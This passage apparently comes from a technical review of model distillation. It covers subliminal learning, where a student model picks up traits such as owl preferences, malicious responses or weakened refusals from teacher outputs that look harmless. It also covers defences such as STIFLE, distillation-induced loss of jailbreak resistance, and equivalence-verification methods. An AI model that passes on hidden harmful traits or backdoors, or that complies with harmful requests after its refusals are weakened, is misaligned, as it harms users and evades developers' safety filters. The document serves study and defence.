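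In one of Wang's examples, Awal, Rochan and Roy tested distilled code models by rewriting programs without changing what the programs do, then checking whether student and teacher still behaved alike. In up to 62% of cases, they found differences in behaviour that comparing accuracy had missed.

Wang proposes a short Distillation Loss Statement with eight items. For Hasan's Qwen student, with an invented use, it might look like this:

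| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Assistant on a phone |
| Main measure of success | Similarity in meaning to the teacher's responses, 0.862 |
| Other important abilities | Refusing the same requests as the teacher |
| How training preserves them | 480 training prompts near the boundary of refusal |
| Difficult cases tested | 120 more prompts of this kind |
| Losses found or not measured | Different refusal decisions on about 12% of test prompts; real requests not tested |
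| Losses accepted, and why | None until someone has reviewed these decisions |
| Consequences for users | The teacher's safety tests do not cover the student |

The statement has no fixed limits for acceptable losses, because a difference that is harmless in a writing assistant could be serious in a medical one. Wang also accepts that some differences are improvements, such as a student being less overconfident than its teacher, and that a narrow, low-risk task may need only a brief statement.

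Wang says that even if developers find these measurements too costly, or can reach the teacher only through its responses, they can still compare repeated answers, refusals and tool use, and should list whatever they could not measure. This is a reasonable minimum, and Hasan's experiments show that much of it is possible with text alone. But developers choose which abilities to list, so they can easily omit a change that nobody thought to look for.

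## Traits a student gains or loses unnoticed

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others found that a student can acquire a trait from its teacher even when the trait appears nowhere in the training data. They called this subliminal learning. They posted the work in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. A developer who lists the abilities a student should keep may still miss such a trait.

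### An owl in a list of numbers

Their best-known experiment goes like this:

1. Tell a language model that it loves owls, using a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). This prompted copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train another copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, on the answers that remain.
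5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated the experiment with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model named the animal, as a percentage, before and after training on the teacher's numbers:

| Teacher's trait | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
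|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.0 | 17.8 |
| Whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Malicious responses | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The teacher in the last row had a prompt that made it misaligned, meaning that it gave malicious answers, but it too wrote only numbers for the student. In a similar test in the original study, the students produced harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia.

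The animal results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for whales. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the outcome depends more on which numbers the teacher happens to write than on the randomness in the student's training.

Training on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so researchers also train control students on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, note that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect in the original study, and that language models asked to inspect the data could not find the trait.

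The owl prompt must still change the numbers slightly, or the student would have nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues measure the change for a list $r$ with a preference gap:

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{owl prompt}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

If the owl prompt makes a list 1.2 times as likely, the gap in log probability is log 1.2, or about 0.18. The gap is negative for some lists, but its average over everything the prompted teacher writes is the KL divergence between the teacher's distributions with and without the prompt, which is never negative. Each list is weak evidence of the prompt, but the student trains on 10,000 of them.

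### One small step towards the teacher

The original study includes a theorem about why such hints can carry an unrelated trait. In simplified form, suppose that the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has the same weights plus a small change $\Delta$. Their outputs on any input then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The product of this change with $\Delta$ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

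$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\, \| J\Delta \|^2 \ge 0$$

A small enough step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input, because a squared length cannot be negative. If the teacher changed through a small gradient step that strengthened a trait, the student's step also strengthens that trait or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, both zero. Its score for owls is $a$, and its score for the number 87 is $a + b$. The teacher has $a = 0.1$, which raises both scores by 0.1. The student trains only on the score for 87. Both weights contribute equally to that score, so gradient descent raises each by 0.05. The student now matches the teacher on 87, and its owl score has also risen by 0.05.

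In another model, the score for owls might be $a - b$, and the same training would leave it at zero. The theorem therefore has to assume shared starting weights, which determine how the outputs are accidentally linked.

The theorem covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may no longer move the student towards the teacher once the teacher is far from the shared start. The size of the effect is also an open question. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows that the signal weakens when the student trains on few outputs relative to the width of the layer that produces them.

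Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over many training steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). They gave small image classifiers one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Without training on any digits, the student classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

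At each step, the researchers compared the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the one for recognising digits. Their cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed the part the two gradients had in common, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. So how well a student matches its training outputs doesn't show whether it has also acquired a trait.

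### A steering direction

The theorem does not identify what changes inside a language model. In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed that the student mainly learns a steering vector. This is a fixed vector that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal vectors. With $h$ for the internal vector and $x$ for a request, they define the teacher's steering vector as the average effect of the prompt:

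$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,h(\text{owl prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,\big]$$

The student's vector is the average change that training makes to $h$ under a neutral prompt. It became more aligned with the teacher's vector as training went on. In control students, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

When the researchers removed the vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Adding the vector to a teacher with no prompt was enough to pass the trait on. Undoing the student's change along its learned direction removed over half of the trait, so other changes may account for a good part of the rest.

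This explains why only some traits transfer. Across 16 animals, the better the vector alone could make an animal the model's favourite, the more often the trained student named that animal (correlation 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect and the students did not acquire the preference.

Hadley and Gultepe's results from August complicate the account. When they biased the teacher with a steering vector, the student learned a closely matching one. When they used a prompt instead, the student acquired the preference at least as strongly, but they found no matching vector. Part of the conflict may come from the choice of vector. Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the prompt the teacher received, while Hadley and Gultepe computed theirs from requests such as "Tell me about owls", which may shift the model differently. But this difference can't explain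 why their attempt to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers also failed. For now, the steering account is well supported in the models Blank and colleagues studied, but less certain elsewhere.

Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in the other. Noise should drown out any meaningful link between owls and numbers, so the increase suggests that the signal depends on accidental links like those in the two-weight example.

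### Teachers and students with different base models

If the links are accidental, a student built on another base model should not pick up the trait. Liu and colleagues tested this in September with three models. For each pair, the student ranked 40,000 of the teacher's lists by preference gap and trained on the top 10,000. These are the percentages of responses that showed the trait:

| Teacher | Trait | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
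|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Owl | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | Owl | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | Owl | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |
| Qwen | Malicious | 45.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama | Malicious | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma | Malicious | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

In every row, the student with the same base model as its teacher has the highest figure, although the malicious Llama teacher hardly affected any student. In five of the six mixed pairs for owls, the chosen lists started with a larger average gap, as scored by the student, than in the matching same-model run, so they did not lack signal. Some of these students moved towards the trait early in training, but the movement did not last.

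The theorem, the steering account and these results all indicate that the signal is specific to one model. For example, Blank and colleagues found that steering a model with its own vector helped it predict its own biased numbers, but helped much less reliably with another model's numbers.

Most compressed students are therefore at little risk, because a small dense model usually starts from different weights than its teacher. The risk is less clear for a student built from parts of its teacher, like the dense models that Kim and colleagues assembled from experts. Such a student starts with many of the teacher's weights, and these experiments did not test one.

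### When the effect disappears

Subliminal learning also depends on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA adapters and varied the rank, which limits how many independent changes an adapter can make to each weight matrix. In one test, the base model named the wolf 8.9% of the time, while students of teachers with a preference for wolves named it 21% of the time at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. They also found that the effect needs an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. The theorem doesn't cover how large the effect is or whether it survives many steps, so these results don't contradict it.

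A null result can also depend on the training settings. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe tuned the training for the same model, and their students named the target animal almost every time.

The system prompt matters just as much. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". The student named the wolf 98% of the time with that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time with Qwen's standard prompt. A developer who tested it only with the standard prompt would have found no unusual interest in wolves.

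### Searching for a trait without naming it

If developers know which trait to expect, they can reduce it. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that applies when the student moves too far in the direction of a known trait. The penalty cut Qwen's malicious responses from 29.5% to 6.4% and its preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no effect on the number task.

A developer who suspects a hidden trait usually doesn't know what it is. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduced STIFLE, a method for this case. One teacher produces datasets for several unrelated tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait of the teacher should change the copies' weights in much the same way every time, while the skills they learn should vary from task to task.

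Suppose there are four datasets, and we measure how far each one moves the weights in two directions:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean / variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The average update, $\bar\Delta$, points mostly towards the skill. Dividing the mean in each direction by its variance gives a vector that points almost entirely towards the trait. In practice nobody knows the two directions in advance, so STIFLE does the same calculation with the whole covariance matrix of the updates, $S$. The estimated trait direction is $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, scaled to length 1.

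Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences, using ten tasks that included lists of colours, computer code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Removing that direction from the student's update eliminated the preference without harming performance on the task. To identify the trait, they pushed the weights far along the direction, until the model mentioned the animal even when asked for the capital of France.

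STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. Anything else the datasets share, such as a writing style, could also produce one, so a person has to interpret the result. The method also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, which someone with only the finished student would not have. The experiments covered one model with 7 billion parameters, adapters of rank 8 and a teacher with the same prompt in every task.

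More seriously, the method can miss a trait that some datasets pass on much more strongly than others. Egan and colleagues argue that this is mostly harmless, because such a trait would not show up reliably in the student either. This argument is less convincing for a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, because an attacker would want it to stay hidden almost all the time. Egan and colleagues leave such conditional traits to future work.

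### Weaker refusals from harmless answers

A favourite animal is a simple trait, as the original researchers acknowledge. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied one that matters more for safety. They weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests, by five different amounts, and had them answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Students with the same base models trained on these answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model then complied with:

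| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The paper summarises the result as the student's increase divided by the teacher's. For Qwen at the strongest setting, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 61%. Llama students took on little of their teacher's change until the teacher complied with nearly everything, and then took on 25–32% of it.

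These answers were ordinary text, so the signal may be less hidden than it is in numbers. A teacher that refuses less may also write fewer warnings, and a student could learn that from the wording. Training students from a different base model would help to show whether they learn from the wording or from a hidden signal. A filter for harmful content would pass the data in either case.

### Truthfulness and ethics

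Distillation can also weaken traits that a developer wants to keep. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes truthfulness and machine ethics as properties that distillation can damage while largely preserving other scores. It measures them by whether a model prefers true statements to common falsehoods and acceptable conduct to unacceptable conduct. Its results include no scores for the teacher models, so they do not show how far either property fell.

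What they do measure is a repair. It uses a small set of paired answers, one good and one bad, and changes the student's weights to favour the good ones. To protect other abilities, it limits changes that would alter the student's predictions on a collection of general text. It needs neither the teacher nor the original training data. These are the results for the largest student in each of two model families, using the general text that gave the larger improvement (lower is better in every column):

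| Student | Property | Score before | Score after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 760 million | Ethics | −3.51 | −3.81 | 16.49 | 16.71 |
| GPT-2, 760 million | Truthfulness | 6.29 | 5.99 | 16.49 | 16.38 |
| Qwen, 1.2 billion | Ethics | −3.42 | −3.71 | 31.56 | 31.67 |
| Qwen, 1.2 billion | Truthfulness | 5.25 | 4.93 | 31.56 | 31.51 |

Shubham and colleagues report improvements of up to 8.55%, but these are percentage changes in log-odds, which are hard to interpret. If the scores are natural logarithms of the odds of a bad answer, a drop of 0.30 cuts those odds by about a quarter. Without the teachers' scores, readers cannot tell whether the repair restored what distillation had removed or improved on the teacher. Perplexity is a narrow check on side effects because it would not show whether the repaired student had become worse at refusing harmful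 requests.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports that students lost some of their own safety after training on a teacher's safe refusals in several languages. The training was supposed to make them harder to jailbreak (to trick into giving harmful answers), but jailbreaks succeeded more often against every student than before training, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the teacher's more nuanced refusals of borderline requests reduced this increase and sometimes reversed it, but the students remained worse at school mathematics.

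### Capabilities without safeguards

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warned that a student trained on another model's outputs can also learn advanced capabilities without inheriting the safeguards that govern their use. Harmless examples may be enough to teach such capabilities, because the skills needed to find and fix a weakness in software also help someone exploit it.

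Some safeguards are separate from the teacher. For example, a company may run a classifier that blocks dangerous requests before the teacher answers them. Even a student that copied the teacher perfectly would not include this classifier, so whoever deploys the student has to supply a new one.

### What to test besides the task

A check limited to the distilled task would have missed nearly all of these changes. A fuller check needs several comparisons, because each can detect something different:

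| Comparison | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| The student before and after distillation | Lost safety, such as weaker refusals |
| The student and a control student of an unmodified teacher | Traits that came from this particular teacher |
| The student and its teacher | Good behaviour that the student never learned |
| The same student under different system prompts | Traits that appear only in some contexts |

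Developers should test a student's refusals, truthfulness and tendency to give harmful advice, even if it was only meant to learn arithmetic. The test prompts should include both the one used in training and the one planned for deployment. Developers should test the exact student they will release, and test it again after any repair.

It also helps to record which base model the teacher and student came from. If they share one, filtering the data is not enough, and the teacher needs a thorough safety test before it generates any training data.

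## Proving that two networks agree

Two models may disagree on prompts that a developer hasn't tested. For small networks, researchers can rule this out with equivalence verification, which proves that two networks agree on every input in a stated region. Most of the proofs about decision trees covered only the tree, but an equivalence proof covers both systems. A property of one therefore also holds for the other, apart from any difference the proof allows.

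There are two common versions. With $f$ and $g$ for the networks and $X$ for the region, $\varepsilon$-equivalence means that

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Top-1 equivalence means that both networks give the highest score to the same answer on every input in $X$.

For ReLU networks, both problems are coNP-complete. Earlier work had shown this for $\varepsilon$-equivalence, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved it for top-1 equivalence. A disagreement is quick to check once found, but no known method can quickly prove agreement for every pair of networks that agree, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Verifiers therefore succeed on some pairs and run out of time on others.

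### Tracking the difference

Suppose one network computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(0.9x), and x lies between 0 and 1. The outputs range from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 0.9. If we know only these two ranges, the difference could be anywhere from −0.9 to 1. But both networks receive the same x, so the difference is 0.1x, which lies between 0 and 0.1.

The gap between the two methods grows with depth. Let $y$ and $y'$ be the outputs so far, and suppose the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 1.9. The new difference is

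$$2y - 1.9y' = (2 - 1.9)\,y + 1.9\,(y - y')$$

The first term comes from the difference between this layer's weights, and the second carries forward the earlier difference. Together they add up to at most 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.29:

| Method | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding each output separately | −0.9 to 1 | −1.71 to 2 |
| Tracking the difference | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.29 |

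If x can also be negative, say from −1 to 1, the difference before the ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so this range still contains the difference between the outputs, but it is wider than the true range of 0 to 0.1. Splitting the region at zero gives the true range, because both outputs are zero on the negative half and the earlier calculation applies to the positive half.

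*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced this approach, which it calls differential verification. The tool tracks the difference layer by layer. If the final range is too wide, it splits the region along the input that seems to affect the difference most, and tries again on each part. Paulsen, Wang and Wang compared 49 networks with copies whose weights had 16 bits instead of 32. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while neither of two tools designed for single networks proved more than 413. One of those tools failed to prove in several hours that a network agrees with an exact copy of itself, which ReluDiff proved in less than a second.

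On a digit-recognition network with 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved agreement around only 22 of 100 images when every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels. It had 30 minutes for each image.

### How far the newer tools reach

Teuber and colleagues built a stronger tool, VeryDiff. It uses a zonotope, a shape whose coordinates are linear functions of the same variables, to represent the possible values in each layer of each network. This preserves more information about which values rise and fall together. A third zonotope represents the difference between the two networks.

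They compared original networks with pruned versions, some of which had received further training. The table shows how many problems each tool proved, and VeryDiff's median speedup on the problems that both tools solved:

| Networks | Other tool | VeryDiff | Other tool's count | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 517 |
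| Aircraft collision avoidance | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| Handwritten digits | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |
| Particle physics | α,β-CROWN | 77 | 18 | 325 |

α,β-CROWN is a leading verifier for single networks, and *NeuroDiff* (2020) describes ReluDiff's successor. The NeuroDiff rows use a slightly different property, so their counts are not comparable with the rows above them. The speedup of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN was set to spend most of its time on preparation. It was also better at finding disagreements, with 110 on the digit networks to VeryDiff's 62.

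Except in the particle-physics tests, each problem had a two-minute limit on one processor core. The largest digit network had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and the regions covered either small changes to all the pixels of an image or larger changes to a few. Teuber and colleagues also warn that current equivalence verifiers do not treat rounding errors rigorously, so a proof about the exact mathematics may not hold for the software.

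Difference tracking works best when the two networks have corresponding neurons and similar weights, as they do after pruning or rounding. If a student is trained from random weights, its neurons don't correspond to its teacher's, even if the two networks have the same design, so the method would probably help little with most distilled models.

Researchers have since applied difference tracking to other problems. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to bound the difference between a network and a version of it built from polynomials. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues bound how much a single network's output can change between two similar inputs. They split the problem according to whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative. Their tool solved more of the 817 test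 problems than the alternatives did.

### Agreement where the original is confident

Tracking the difference does not help with top-1 equivalence. Even if we prove that each score differs by at most 1 between the networks, the new network may choose a different answer when the original's top answer leads by only 0.5. Pruning nearly always changes some of these close decisions, so top-1 equivalence is usually false on a large region.

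Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same answer only where the original network's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability, is at least $\delta$. In that case the top score leads every other score by at least

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)$$

At 90% confidence, the top score leads every other score by at least 2.2. If each score changes by at most 1, the lead shrinks by at most 2, so the answer stays the same.

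This made proofs possible on much larger regions than the neighbourhood of one image. The particle-physics row in the table uses this property, on networks with at most 160 hidden neurons. However, the guarantee does not cover inputs on which the original has low confidence, where the networks are most likely to disagree. For three networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the original was at least 99.99999% confident.

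### Agreement on nearly all inputs

Another way to relax the requirement is to allow a few exceptions. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) calculate a lower bound on the share of a region where the two outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$. They tested this on an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, allowing 30 pixels to vary. With 5% of the network pruned, NeuroDiff could prove agreement for changes of up to 0.31 in those pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Requiring agreement on only 99.99% of the region raised the limit to 0.37.

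That is a modest gain for giving up certainty about every input. A developer could get similar assurance by testing 30,000 random inputs from the same region and finding no difference above $\varepsilon$, although that result, unlike the calculated bound, could be due to chance.

### Transformers and programs

Verifiers can handle much larger models when the two versions differ only in how software organises the same arithmetic. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a tool that joins the two computation graphs and applies rewrite rules, such as $2x + 3x = 5x$, to find parts that compute the same thing. The tool can catch an error introduced when engineers rewrite a model to run faster, but it can't show that a student with different weights matches its teacher.

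A solver can also compare part of a transformer with a program. Huang and colleagues accepted a recovered program if it matched the network on 90% of sampled inputs. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a solver instead searches a stated set of inputs for any that make the program and the extracted part of the network differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two agree on the whole set. The proof applies to a version of the network with exact arithmetic, so the researchers separately check that this version behaves like the network that is actually run.

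### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a network to shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers answered correctly for 99.92% of all possible lists.

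Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on this accuracy. A program that returns the largest number is always right, so any such bound is also a lower bound on how often the network agrees with that program.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ lists of four numbers, or about 17 million. There are about 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers, too many to try. A shorter proof could use the network's mechanism. Each step up in a number's value multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The head therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

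Take the list 50, 20, 7, 31. The head averages the contributions of the numbers, so the effect of having both 20 and 7 lies between the effects of having only one of them. If the network is right on 50, 20, 20, 31, on 50, 7, 7, 31 and on the other lists of this kind, it must also be right on the original list. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. A still shorter proof considers numbers in pairs and assumes the worst about the rest:

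| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The difference comes from lists that the networks get right but the proof has to count as wrong because it can't rule out an error.

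Small errors are harder to bound when they combine. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The product is close to a simple pattern in which the score depends only on a number's size. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. Larger models have many more steps at which this could happen, and there may be no short explanation of why the real errors stay small.

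These proofs also strictly test an explanation, because a wrong or incomplete explanation leads to a longer proof or a weaker bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare explanations of networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. Its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did, and the proved accuracy was close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to an MLP layer, which it explains as approximating an integral. The aim is to bound the layer's behaviour from its weights alone, without running it on every input.

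According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using such proofs on larger models is that people have to write them by hand. Automating this would help, but the proofs would still need a way to control how errors combine.

### Equal outputs from different computations

Proving that two systems agree on every input in a set doesn't show how either one gets its answers. Suppose two systems add three digits. One adds the first two digits and then the third, while the other looks up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 1,000 possible inputs. Trying all 1,000 proves that they agree. But for 12 + 5 + 4, the first system gives 21 and the table has no entry. A network that had memorised the table would still output something, but we would have no reason to expect 21.

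Intervention tests can reveal such differences without new inputs. They swap an internal value in both systems and compare the effects:

1. Run the addition rule on 2 + 3 + 4. After two digits, its running sum is 5.
2. Run it on 6 + 1 + 8 and save the running sum, which is 7.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the 5 with the saved 7. The output changes from 9 to 11.
4. Make the same swap in the network, copying the activations that supposedly hold the running sum from the second run into the first.

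If the network also outputs 11, this is evidence that those activations play the same role as the running sum. The lookup table has no running sum to swap. Replacing its first digit with the 6 gives 13, and replacing its second digit with the 1 gives 7, but replacing both gives 11, as if the pair of digits were a running sum. A successful swap is therefore weak evidence if researchers can search the network for any combination of parts that gives the right result.

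*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a general result by Sutter and others that, under mild assumptions, almost any network can appear to implement a given algorithm if there are no limits on how researchers match the parts. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the part and predicting the effects before they run the test, and by trying many swaps.

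### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Sun and Toneva's own method, from March 2026, tests whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The method works like this:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm.
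2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal vectors into another's, and the reverse.
3. Check whether a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. Repeat this many times from both sides.

If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. With $w$ for the share of comparisons in which it is closer, the score is

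$$1 - |2w - 1|$$

A share of 50% gives a score of 1, a share of 90% gives 0.2, and a share of 100% gives 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy would hardly distinguish them. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01.

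They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If a small model and a large one share a mechanism, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

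Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it identifies parts of speech, the score was 0.48, higher than the average for two different sorting algorithms. They also prove that the similarity of internal vectors limits how different two mechanisms can be, but this limit loosens as the mechanisms are described more abstractly.

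The method also requires someone to first find the circuit, the parts of the network that matter for the task. Models in the same family share much of their design and training data, which could also explain the language-model result by making their internal vectors similar even if their mechanisms differed. Testing a task that both families solve in the same way would show whether the score depends on the mechanism or the family.
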